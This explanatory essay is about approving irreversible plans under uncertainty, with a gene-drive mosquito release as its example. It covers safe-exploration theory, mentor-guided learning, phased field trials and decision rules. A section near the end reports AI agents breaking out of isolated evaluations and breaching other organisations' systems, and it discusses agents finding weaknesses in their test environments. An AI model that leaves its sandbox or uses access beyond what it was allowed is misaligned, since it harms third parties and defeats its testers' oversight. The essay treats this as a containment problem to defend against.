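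Another option is to design the wider system so that nobody has to make such a strong claim. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which plant designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its developers claimed. Any further protection a plant needed had to come from separate safety mechanisms. The ministry could similarly ask for a strain that dies out after a few generations unless someone releases more, so that approval no longer depends on proving that a permanent change is safe.

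## Learning through limited and reversible steps

A strain that dies out unless someone releases more would also let the ministry learn while the plan is under way. The ministry could release a few thousand insects in one village, compare the result with its forecast, and stop if the strain did harm. It could then post-audit each step, even though nobody can repeat the whole plan. This is constrained exploration, which means learning only through actions believed to leave a safe way back.

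### Splitting the plan at its points of no return

The ministry can turn a plan into auditable steps as follows:

1. Mark every action that nobody could undo. These are the points of no return.
2. Put as many reversible steps as possible before them, starting with the most informative.
3. Write down in advance which results would stop the plan, and who has the authority to stop it.
4. Archive a forecast for each step.
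5. Audit each step before starting the next, and correct the remaining forecasts.

The order of the steps matters because a step that ends the plan saves the cost of all later steps. Suppose a cage experiment costs $1 million and has a 30% chance of revealing a fatal fault, while a wildlife survey costs $10 million and has a 10% chance. If the ministry starts with the cages, it expects to spend 1 + 0.7 × 10, or $8 million. If it starts with the survey, it expects to spend 10 + 0.9 × 1, or $10.9 million. When the steps are independent, the expected cost is lowest if the steps with the highest chance of ending the plan per dollar come first.

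Planners need to set stopping conditions in advance because people who have spent years on a plan can explain away almost any result. Kahneman's curriculum team carried on after hearing that 40% of similar teams had failed. A condition such as "stop if a marked mosquito turns up more than 5 kilometres from the village" leaves less room for argument.

The condition also has to allow for slow reporting. If the strain's range doubles every month and the laboratory needs three months to process the traps, the range will be eight times as large by the time the ministry reads the result. A ministry that can tolerate a range of 40 kilometres would therefore have to set its stopping threshold at a measured range of 5 kilometres.

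How much the audits improve the later forecasts depends on how far the steps share their errors. Suppose each step's error has two independent parts, each with a variance of one. The first part is the same for every step, perhaps because the world model overrates the mosquitoes' survival, and the second is peculiar to the step. After k audits, the best estimate of the shared part is k/(k + 1) times the average error so far. Once the ministry subtracts that estimate, the error in the next forecast has a variance of

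1 + 1/(k + 1).

The last column of the table makes the final step less like the others, by giving its own part a variance of four.

| Steps audited | Standard deviation of the next step's error | The same, for an unusual final step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 2.12 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 2.06 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 2.02 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few audits. Audits cannot remove error specific to the final step, no matter how many are done, and they barely narrow the range if that step is unusual.

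### Harms that small steps don't reveal

Some effects appear only at full scale. If a fish species can find other food until most of a river basin's mosquito larvae are gone, a trial in ten villages won't affect it. Others can happen at any scale but are too rare for a small trial to catch. If something goes badly wrong in one village in 10,000, a ten-village trial has a 0.1% chance of revealing it, while a release across 20,000 villages has an 86% chance of causing it at least once.

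An early audit can miss delayed effects. Suppose malaria parasites take five years on average to adapt to the engineered mosquitoes, with the same chance of adapting each year. An audit after one year has an 18% chance of catching this, and an audit after three years has a 45% chance. Waiting ten years would raise the chance to 86%, but people would go on dying of malaria in the meantime, so the ministry has to weigh the better chance of detection against those deaths.

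### Traps, and learners that try everything

Theorists use the term "trap" for a state from which there is no return. They usually model the problem as a Markov decision process, in which an agent observes its current state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probability of moving to each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action.

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees assume the process is ergodic, meaning the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. As Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, this is rarely true of physical systems, which would break long before such an algorithm had finished exploring. A robot helicopter that crashes while learning to fly can't recover on its own.

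*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of why some such assumption is necessary. An agent has two actions. One leads to "Heaven", where it receives a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to "Hell", where it receives 0. The agent can't leave either place, and it can't tell which action is which.

Over 100 steps, the wrong choice leads to a loss of 99. An agent that picks the first action with probability p loses 99 × (1 − p) on average if that action leads to Heaven, and 99 × p if it leads to Hell. Whatever p is, at least one of these losses is 49.5 or more, so no method can guarantee a small loss.

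Adding a safe alternative doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that every month the ministry can either spray, which is worth 0.5 and changes nothing permanently, or release the gene drive, which leads to a permanent state worth either 1 or 0 a month. If it has a 1% chance of releasing the drive each month, the chance that it still hasn't done so is 37% after 100 months and less than 1% after 500. A ministry that keeps experimenting like this will eventually release the drive, and if the permanent state is worth 0, it will be stuck there.

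The ministry could experiment less and less often, trying the release with a probability of 1/4 in the first month, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on. The chance that it never tries the release is then one half. If it never does, it won't learn whether the release would have been better, and if it would have been, the ministry loses 0.5 a month forever. The ministry is certain to try the release eventually only if the monthly probabilities add up to infinity (or if one of them is 100%). Every schedule therefore leaves it either certain to enter the trap, if there is one, or at risk of never learning whether the release is better.

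*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves a much more general version for agents that are asymptotically optimal, meaning they eventually act as well as possible from wherever they have ended up. Such an agent has to try everything over and over, so with probability one, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either gets destroyed or loses the ability to get destroyed, which for most agents would mean losing many other abilities too.

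The theorem assumes that the agent can't count on near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that could would have no reason to keep exploring. It also uses the strong form of asymptotic optimality. But asymptotic optimality is a strange standard for a ministry to adopt anyway. An agent that has fallen into Hell still meets it, because no action available there would do better.

A learner therefore needs another source of information about the actions it hasn't tried. It might start with beliefs about how the world works, know that similar actions have similar results, or ask someone who knows more.

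### Keeping a return possible

Moldovan and Abbeel give the agent a prior over how the world might work and a home state to which it may have to return. The agent may follow an exploration policy only if it would have a probability of at least δ of getting home if recalled at a random time. A helicopter that meets this condition with δ = 0.98 can land safely at least 98% of the time when its operator ends the experiment.

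The probability has to account for both bad luck and the agent's ignorance, so it isn't enough to check that some way back exists in every possible world. If the way home is the upper path in one world and the lower path in another, and the agent doesn't know which world it is in, it can be certain that a way back exists and still get lost half the time. The ministry would be in this position if it knew that one of two recall methods would work, but not which one, and could try only one.

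The other shortcut is to average over the possible worlds before planning. Suppose the ministry thinks there is a 50% chance that an insecticide kills the engineered strain. If it treats each spraying as having an independent 50% chance of success, it will conclude that ten sprayings have a 99.9% chance of working. But if the strain is resistant, all ten will fail, so the true chance is still 50%.

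Moldovan and Abbeel also reject sorting states into safe and unsafe ones, because the same action can be part of a safe policy or an unsafe one, depending on what the agent does next and how often.

"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" proves that deciding whether any policy has at least a required chance of return, δ, is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always works for large problems. The paper's algorithm uses a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. It first finds the policy most likely to get home from each state, with a penalty for uncertainty about the terrain, and then explores as much as it can while keeping the chance of return at or above δ. The agent stays within this limit but may pass up some safe exploration. In one test, the penalty was twice as large as necessary.

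In a test of this approach, a simulated rover explored two square kilometres of real Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. It could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could get stuck in a crater.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A requirement of 98% based on averaged dynamics did just as badly. Caution can therefore increase what an explorer learns, but the results don't show that 70% is a good requirement, because the score doesn't penalize losing the rover. The results also cover only one area of Mars. Even 98% may be too low if the ministry plans many expeditions, since 50 independent expeditions at that level would have only a 36% chance of all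 returning.

The method works only if the agent can learn about a place before going there. The rover could measure the height of distant ground and tell from the slope whether it could climb back. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) points out that Moldovan and Abbeel assume the agent already knows how to infer a state's dynamics from observable features. For a gene drive, nobody knows which observable features of a region would show that the ministry could still recall the drive.

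### Expanding a set of safe choices

If a bad trial does harm but doesn't change the outcome of the next trial, the learner only needs to avoid bad trials and doesn't need a way back to a safe state. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for this case. One application was choosing electrical stimulation patterns for patients with spinal cord injuries, where doctors want to find the most helpful pattern without trying a painful one.

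Each choice x has an unknown value f(x), and a choice is safe if its value is at least some threshold h. The learner starts with a seed set of choices it knows to be safe. It also knows a number L that limits how fast the value can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y).

After some noisy trials of x, the learner has a lower confidence bound l(x) on its value. It can add another choice y to the safe set if

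l(x) − L × distance(x, y) ≥ h.

Suppose that h is 0, L is 2, and trials at setting 1 give a lower bound of 3. Settings up to 2.5 are safe, since the value can fall by at most 3 over that distance. If trials at 2.5 give a lower bound of 1, the safe set grows to 3.0. If trials at 3.0 give a lower bound of 0.2, it grows only to 3.1. The best setting might be 6, but if every setting between 4 and 5 is harmful, the learner can never prove that 6 is safe.

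The theorem therefore applies only to choices that the learner can reach safely. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the allowed chance of failure, every trial is safe and, after enough trials, the learner finds a choice within ε of the best of these.

The confidence bounds need a second smoothness assumption, an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures its complexity. In the usual formula, given in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024), the width of the bounds depends directly on this norm, so the user has to know how complex the function is before exploring it. Fiedler and colleagues say such a limit is very hard to derive in practice. Even with a valid limit, the usual bounds can be so wide that the learner never explores.

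As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had used a rule of thumb for the width, which voids the safety guarantee, though the trials might still have been safe. They propose a version whose safety doesn't depend on the norm. It still needs L, and if the true L in the example is 4 rather than 2, the value at setting 2.5 could be −3.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines a smooth safety limit with the ability to return, and tests this on a smaller patch of the same Martian terrain. A rover that stayed safe but didn't plan for its return soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A rover that considered only whether it could return attempted unsafe moves, and one that explored at random eventually attempted one too. The combined method explored over 80% of the area it could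 safely reach, while another safe method covered only a small part in the same number of steps.

The ministry could plausibly assume that a small change in the number of sterile males it releases has a small effect, since 11,000 would probably do much the same as 10,000. This assumption fails for some gene drives, which spread through a population only if they start above a certain share of it and otherwise die out. If that share is 50%, releases that reach 49% and 51% have opposite outcomes, and the ministry could not predict the change from a series of successful small releases.

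### Asking a mentor for help

Plaut and colleagues let the agent learn about dangerous actions without trying them. At each of T steps, it can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current state. The agent never observes its reward, and nobody resets it after a mistake. Both its regret (the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's) and the number of times it asks must grow more slowly than T.

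The agent and the mentor start in the same state and then follow separate trajectories. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the regret is T − 1. Many earlier definitions of regret would have compared them only in the states that the agent reached, so the regret would not have included the loss from being in Hell.

The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- Advice carries over to similar states. If the agent does in one state what the mentor did in another, the probabilities of what happens next change by at most L times the distance between them.
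- The agent knows a limited set of policies that includes the mentor's. The number d measures how varied this set is.
- The next state is somewhat unpredictable. No group of states is more than 1/σ times as likely as under some fixed baseline distribution. (A second version drops this but limits the set of policies more strictly.)
- The agent observes its state fully and can measure how far it is from states it has asked about.

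If n numbers describe each state, there is then an algorithm for which

regret ≤ C × L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ),

where C is a constant. The number of questions grows with the same power of T. Since the exponent is below one, both the average regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks go to zero as T grows.

Without the limit on the set of policies, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. Plaut and colleagues proved this in their earlier paper.

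#### Why the method works

The agent learns to predict the mentor's actions, and occasionally asks the mentor at random to improve its predictions. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for an earlier state within a distance ε of the current one where the mentor took that action. If there isn't one, it asks the mentor and copies the mentor's action.

The proof has three parts, which are easiest to follow with n = 1 and a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. With these values, the algorithm sets ε to 0.001 and makes about 32,000 random queries.

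1. With that many questions, a standard result on prediction limits the agent to about 32 wrong predictions.
2. When the agent acts on a wrong prediction, the mentor has taken the same action in a state at most 0.001 away. Each mistake therefore adds at most L × 0.001 to the risk, and all of them together add about L × 0.03. The agent also asks whenever its state is unfamiliar, but about 1,000 such questions are enough to cover the range of states at that spacing.
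3. Plaut and colleagues split regret into the cost of being in worse states than the mentor and the cost of choosing worse actions there. The added risk limits how far the agent's states can drift from the mentor's. At each step, the drift costs at most about L × 0.03, so over a million steps it costs at most about L × 32,000. The cost of worse actions is much smaller.

The second part matters most for irreversible harm because the total added risk, not only the average risk per step, shrinks as T grows. The agent makes more mistakes over a longer period, but it also sets a stricter standard for what counts as familiar, which lowers the total risk by more than the extra mistakes raise it.

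The guarantee weakens quickly when describing a state takes more numbers:

| Numbers needed to describe a state | Exponent | Share of a million steps on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% |
| 5 | 11/12 | 32% |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% |

These shares again leave out constants and logarithms. With ten numbers, the share would fall to 1% only after about 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It requires a lot of computation and a perfect way to recognise unfamiliar states, which nobody has. They suggest that starting the agent with recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions.

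#### Who could be the mentor?

Their examples of mentors are a doctor who supervises AI surgeons and a backup driver in an autonomous car. Both have handled thousands of similar cases. No one has released a self-spreading gene drive, so no one could advise the ministry from experience.

The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do almost as well as the mentor. If a panel of biologists would approve a release with a 30% chance of disaster, an agent that copies them has nearly zero regret and about a 30% chance of disaster. The theorem also concerns what happens as T grows. On its first step the agent has no earlier advice, so it asks the mentor and copies them, and for a single release the ministry gains nothing over asking the panel directly.

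A more capable AI system could serve as the mentor, but it might share the planner's errors, as a second world model can. A mentor who always refuses is much easier to find. An agent learning from that mentor would learn to refuse too. It would have no regret as the theorem defines it, but the ministry would never learn whether the release was worth making.

Plaut and colleagues discuss a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy that requires less of the mentor. In a world with a limited number of states, the agent can eventually do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. The mentor has to know which actions are safe, but not which is best. This could help with the earlier steps of the ministry's plan, where entomologists know which cage experiments and sterile releases are safe. But nobody knows whether the open release of a gene drive is safe.

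### Abstaining without a mentor

In the model by Liaw and Plaut described earlier, the agent has no mentor and can only commit, for a reward of at most 1, or abstain, for a reward of 0. Their October 2025 paper proves that no method works if every situation is very far from the one familiar situation where committing gives a positive reward, but that an agent can succeed if most situations are close enough to it.

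The agent has to be careful from the start. Suppose the chance that a situation lies more than r units from the familiar one is 1/r, for every r above 1. Very distant situations are then common enough that the average distance is infinite. If the reward for committing falls by L per unit of distance, an agent that always commits on its first occasion has an infinite expected loss. Many standard algorithms commit on the first occasion because they begin by trying every action once.

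Liaw and Plaut's algorithm sets a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius of ln T, where T is the number of occasions, and abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cubes and tracks the average reward in each. The agent commits in a cube unless the average is low enough to show that committing is harmful, after allowing for noise and for differences within the cube. With a million occasions, the radius is 13.8, so committing once can lose at most about 13.8 × L. That loss is bad, but small compared with what the agent can gain over all the occasions.

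If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most a constant times

(L + s²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where s measures the noise in the rewards.

The second term comes from abstaining outside the region, where the agent gives up at most 1 each time. Out of a million occasions, the agent expects about one outside the region if the chance of a distance beyond r is e⁻ʳ, and about 72,000 if it is 1/r. In both cases, the number of abstentions shrinks as a share of T as T grows.

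The first term comes from committing inside the region. Let w be the width of a cube. In a clearly harmful cube, the agent commits only a limited number of times before it can detect the harm from its record. The total loss from these commitments over all the cubes is about 1/w^(n+1), ignoring logarithms. In a cube where committing is only slightly harmful, the agent may never detect the harm, but it loses only about w per commitment, or w × T in total. Narrower cubes increase the first loss and reduce the second, and the two balance when w is T^(−1/(n+2)).

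The algorithm is less cautious than SafeOpt in one respect. SafeOpt tries a choice only after establishing that it is safe, while Liaw and Plaut's agent keeps committing in the trusted region until it has evidence of harm. Their approach is reasonable if the agent can survive the harm. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no loss in their model is unconditionally irreparable, since any given loss becomes tolerable if T is large enough. The model has no traps, and the agent has to know L and the amount of noise.

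The ministry could therefore use this approach for spraying schedules, where it makes many similar decisions and can tolerate some bad ones. The algorithm would abstain on the gene drive because the release is far from any familiar case. Abstaining could be a mistake, but the algorithm has no safe way to test this.

### Phased testing of modified mosquitoes

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on testing genetically modified mosquitoes in 2014 and revised it in 2021. It divides testing into four phases, and developers have to decide before each new phase whether the evidence is good enough to go on. How easily they can go back depends on the strain:

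| Phase | Setting | Going back with a strain that dies out | Going back with a self-spreading gene drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory and indoor cages | Destroy the insects | Destroy the insects, if none have escaped |
| 2 | Confined field trials | Stop and wait | Only if the confinement holds |
| 3 | Open releases of increasing size | Stop releasing and wait | Probably impossible |
| 4 | Wide use, with monitoring | Stop releasing and wait longer | Probably impossible |

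In Burkina Faso, the research consortium Target Malaria started with a mosquito strain that couldn't spread. In 2019 it released several thousand genetically modified sterile males in the village of Bana and tracked them. They survived less well and travelled less far than unmodified males. A planner could use this result to correct forecasts for later strains, as a firm does after a post-audit. In August 2025, shortly after the release of a second strain without a gene drive, the government ordered the project to stop. Stopping was still possible because neither strain could spread through the wild population on its own.

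Even a strain designed to die out can leave genes behind. In the Brazilian city of Jacobina, Oxitec released millions of male mosquitoes modified to carry a gene meant to kill their offspring. A few offspring survived and bred. In 2019, Evans and colleagues reported finding other genes from the released strain in the local mosquitoes. The journal later published an expression of concern about how the paper presented its findings, and nobody has shown that the genes did any harm. But if a ministry had defined "reversible" as leaving the wild population genetically unchanged, the release would not have met that definition.

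A self-spreading gene drive is much harder to take back because a small release doesn't stay small. Let q be the drive's share of the gene copies in the population. If every insect that inherits one copy passes the drive to all its offspring, an offspring lacks the drive only if it gets an ordinary copy from two parents with no drive to pass on. With random mating and no cost to the insects, the share after one generation is

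1 − (1 − q)².

The ordinary share, 1 − q, is squared in every generation, so after t generations it is (1 − q) raised to the power 2ᵗ.

| Generation | Drive starts at 1% | Drive starts at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 5 | 28% | 0.3% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 10% |
| 15 | practically 100% | 96% |

Making the release a hundred times smaller delays a gene drive's spread by only about seven generations. Real drives would spread more slowly, because mosquitoes don't mate at random across a whole region and may evolve resistance. A very small release could also die out by chance. But the ministry can't make the step reversible just by releasing fewer insects, as it could with sterile males.

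Researchers have proposed stopping one drive by releasing a second that blocks or overwrites it. This would be a way back in Moldovan and Abbeel's sense only if the ministry had good evidence that it would work in the wild, and getting that evidence could require another self-spreading release. The second drive also wouldn't bring back other species lost in the meantime.

The evidence for approving the first open release of a self-spreading drive therefore has to come from cages, confined trials and strains that can't spread. In 2018, researchers in London reported that a drive had wiped out caged populations of a malaria mosquito within 7 to 11 generations. This result supports the forecast that the drive can spread, but it doesn't support any forecast about a region's wildlife.

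A release on an isolated island would be a better intermediate step than an open release on the mainland, provided that boats and wind don't carry the insects away. So would a drive designed to run out after a limited number of generations. Either would make the last step more like something the ministry had already audited.

### A trial is reversible only if its containment holds

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation that was supposed to be isolated. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. The companies could end the tests, but they couldn't undo what their AI had already done to other organisations' systems.

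A stopping condition such as "stop if the agent leaves the test environment" is of little use if the testers are not the first to notice that it has left. In this case, Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

The ministry has to make a separate forecast of the probability that containment will fail. The chance of an escape builds up over many trials, as the risk of ruin does over many decisions. By the rule of three, the ministry needs about 3,000 clean trials to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial in 10,000 leads to an escape, 3,000 trials have a 26% chance of causing at least one. Past a certain point, more testing can add more risk than it rules out, especially when one escaped gene drive could start the release that the tests were meant to inform.

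The best protection is a barrier that still works if the main containment fails. Researchers can keep tropical mosquitoes in a cold country, where an escaped insect is unlikely to survive the winter or find a mate. Similarly, testers of an AI agent can keep real credentials and outside connections out of the test environment, so that a monitoring failure alone doesn't give the agent access to anything important.

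A capable agent may find a weakness in its test environment while pursuing its task, whereas caged mosquitoes don't look for one. The fact that an environment contained a weaker agent is therefore only limited evidence that it will contain a stronger one. Until testers have better evidence, they should treat a trial of the stronger agent as possibly irreversible and require the same approval as for an irreversible step.

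## Deciding whether to act on the uncertainty that remains

Once the ministry has corrected the forecast, had other models score the plan, and run every trial it can safely contain, it still has to decide whether to execute the plan, shrink it, wait, or refuse.

Suppose that, after all corrections, the plan gains 100 with probability 0.95 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.05. Refusing means carrying on with bed nets and counts as 0. Executing now is worth

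0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

Waiting a year costs 10, mostly in malaria cases that the release would have prevented. If the ministry will know by the end of the year which way the plan would turn out, it can go ahead in the good case and refuse in the bad one, so waiting is worth

0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 − 10 = 85.

If the year reveals nothing, the ministry faces the same gamble a year late, and waiting is worth 45 − 10, or 35.

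The ministry could also release a tenth of the insects first and the rest a year later if nothing goes wrong. If the first tenth reveals the outcome and limits the loss to 100, this plan is worth 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 − 10, or 80.

| Choice | Value if the year reveals the outcome | Value if it reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Execute now | 45 | 45 |
| Release a tenth first | 80 | 35 |
| Wait | 85 | 35 |
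| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

Waiting and shrinking the plan are the best choices in the first column but worse than executing it in the second. A self-spreading gene drive probably belongs in the second column, and a small release may not even limit the loss.

### The value of keeping an option open

Two papers explain why a chance to learn changes the decision. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the irreversible development of a natural area. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

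The ministry would make this mistake if it compared 45 for executing with 35 for waiting, because 35 is the value of waiting only if it will do the same thing next year whatever it learns. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) corrects for this by subtracting the value of the forgone information from the value of the irreversible action. The value of the information is the value of waiting with it minus the value of waiting without it, 85 − 35, or 50. Executing then scores −5 against 35 for waiting, so the ministry correctly waits. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, measures the same thing against a different baseline, the best choice that doesn't involve waiting (85 − 45, or 40).

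An approver who has already compared all the choices, as in the table, shouldn't add either figure. Fisher and Hanemann agree with one of their critics that the charge is a result of a properly structured analysis, not a separate benefit to estimate and add. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's warning that an irreversible action can still be the right one. If waiting cost 60 instead of 10, the ministry should execute the plan now, even if it would learn everything by waiting the year.

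People seem to understand that expecting more information later is a reason to commit less now. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects' choices strongly supported Henry's prediction that people would act this way. It is less clear how much the effect matters in real decisions. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the chance to learn justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn first accounted for more than 75% of what they would pay.

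### When waiting teaches too little

A year of research will rarely reveal the outcome for certain. If the research has a chance s of exposing a disastrous plan and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 35 + 50s. This exceeds the 45 from executing at once only if s is above 20%. False alarms raise that threshold because they make the ministry refuse good plans. If the research has a 60% chance of exposing a bad plan and a 30% chance of flagging a good one as bad, waiting is worth 36.5, less than executing at once.

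The speed of learning matters as much as its accuracy. If each year of waiting reduces the payoff by 10 and has a chance q of settling the question, the average wait is 1/q years, and waiting for an answer is worth 95 − 10/q. That is 75 if q is 50%, but −5 if q is 10%. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches a similar result for cutting carbon emissions. Waiting can be best when scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early cuts are better when learning is slow and a tipping point may be near.

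Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, where information comes from research or the passage of time, from dependent learning, where it comes only from the irreversible action itself. For example, an oil company may have to drill to find out whether a structure contains oil. If learning is dependent, waiting yields no information, so the usual reason for holding back can disappear and the case for doing at least a little of the action gets stronger. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* makes the same point about releasing genetically modified organisms.

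Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning is usually the more relevant case for environmental decisions, since biologists can study a forest without cutting it down. The ministry has already done much of this learning through its cage studies and surveys, and the remaining questions are increasingly ones that only a release can answer. Whether a small release helps then depends on how much it reveals and whether its harm stays small, and the harm from a self-spreading drive is hard to keep small.

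So delay is worthwhile only when it brings information, and a one-shot plan may not provide the information the approver needs. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out one exception, which is when the action itself improves during the delay. If a year's work on the strain cuts the chance of disaster from 5% to 3%, waiting is worth 57 even if the ministry learns nothing else about the outcome.

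According to *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (2026), more precise information can make an irreversible collapse more likely if people's beliefs trigger the collapse, as in a bank run. This problem doesn't arise with mosquitoes, because they don't react to forecasts, but someone deciding whether to approve a bank rescue would have to consider who else will see the results of a test.

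### Four decision rules applied to one plan

If waiting won't help, the ministry has to choose between executing and refusing. Let p be the probability of the loss. The plan's expected value is 100(1 − p) − 1,000p, which simplifies to 100 − 1,100p. Four common rules give these verdicts:

| Rule | Execute if | p = 0.05 | p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100 − 1,100p > 0 | Execute (45) | Refuse (−10) |
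| Cap of 5% on the chance of catastrophe | p ≤ 0.05 | Execute, just | Refuse |
| Maximin, where the worst plausible model doubles p | 100 − 1,100 × 2p > 0 | Refuse (−10) | Refuse (−120) |
| Good enough (at least 20) with a twofold margin | 80/(1,100p) ≥ 2 | Refuse (1.45) | Refuse (0.73) |

#### Expected value

The verdict changes at p = 1/11, or about 9.1%. The best argument for this rule is that it counts everyone the decision affects, including people who will catch malaria if the ministry refuses. A government that applies the rule to many independent decisions, each with a survivable loss, will also do better on average than with any other rule.

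The rule needs a single figure for p, which the ministry may have little basis for choosing. A favorable average doesn't help after a loss that ends everything. The rule also needs the corrected gain. If 100 were the planner's raw forecast and the ministry should have halved it, the plan would be worth −2.5 even at p = 0.05.

#### A cap on the probability of catastrophe

Under this rule, the ministry rejects every plan whose chance of catastrophe exceeds a limit and picks the best of the rest. A planner can't get a dangerous plan approved by forecasting a larger gain, which is an advantage after a wide search. Quantilization enforces a similar limit if the ministry has an audited set of plans to draw from.

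But a cap on risk doesn't account for the plan's benefits. Under a 1% cap, the ministry would reject a plan with a 1.1% risk even if it would end malaria everywhere. Any cap is also somewhat arbitrary, and the risks add up across many plans that each just meet it. It is also hard to show that a plan meets the cap, since even a 1% cap takes about 300 representative trials without a failure.

#### Maximin

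Maximin compares the choices by their worst results. Here the ministry calculates each choice's expected value under every plausible model and picks the choice whose lowest value is highest:

choose the action a that maximises min over models m of E_m[value of a].

Maximin is sensible when the evidence can't establish which model is right, and it protects against a planner that has found the one model in which its plan looks good. It is also compatible with valuing keeping options open. *A Non-Bayesian Approach to Decision-Making with Irreversibilities* applies maximin to the problem that Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied and gets broadly similar results, though the quantities differ considerably.

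The difficulty is deciding which models are plausible. A single model with p above 9.1% is enough to block the plan, and somebody can nearly always build one. A stricter version uses the worst outcome instead of the worst model, so it would reject the plan at any p above zero.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable under certain conditions. Roughly, the decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with unacceptable outcomes. The ministry may meet the first and third conditions, but it can't care little about further gains, because those gains are lives. *There is no core to precaution* rejects Gardiner's approach. It argues that no single rule can capture precaution, and instead offers a few precautionary practices from navigation.

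#### Good enough, with a wide margin

The last rule is to set an acceptable result, say 20, and work out how wrong the estimate of p could be before the plan falls short of it. If the estimate is 0.05, the plan still delivers 20 as long as the true p is no more than 1.45 times as large. Ben-Haim has long argued for making decisions this way, and calls the approach info-gap theory.

With only one plan to judge, the rule works almost exactly like maximin. It becomes more useful when the ministry can shrink the plan. Suppose a strain that dies out on its own would gain 30 or lose 50, also with a 5% chance of the loss. Its expected value is 26, compared with 45 for the larger plan, but would still be 20 if the chance of loss were 2.5 times the estimate. The ministry would give up 19 in expected value for a plan that tolerates a much larger error in the forecast.

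The approver has to choose the acceptable result and the margin, and could adjust them to get the verdict they prefer. A wide margin around the estimate also gives little protection if the estimate is wildly wrong. For example, if a plan's result is acceptable only up to a risk of 12.5%, it will be unacceptable if the true risk is 40%.

### The evidence may not separate 5% from 10%

Expected value and the 5% cap both give different answers at p = 0.05 and p = 0.10. Suppose the ministry's best evidence is a record of 20 species that other governments introduced to control pests. If one introduction ended in disaster, the rate is 5%, and if two did, it is 10%. The decision could therefore depend on whether a historian classifies the introduction of one lizard as a disaster or a nuisance. The 95% interval for one disaster in 20 cases runs from about 0.1% to 25%, which includes both rates.

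A ministry testing whether the rate is 5%, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm, would need roughly 150 comparable cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 10%. Ten clean trials would be weak evidence, because they would happen 60% of the time if the rate were 5% and 35% of the time if it were 10%. A reviewer who started at even odds would move to about 63 to 37 in favor of 5%.

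Waiting a year for researchers to estimate p more precisely could be worse than executing now. If 5% and 10% are equally likely, the average is 7.5% and executing now is worth 17.5. If research settles which figure is right, the ministry will execute at 5% and gain 45 on average, or refuse at 10% and get 0. These two outcomes average 22.5, but the delay reduces that to 12.5. Learning the probability of a disaster is worth much less than learning whether the disaster will happen, because even a perfect estimate of 5% leaves the 5% risk in place.

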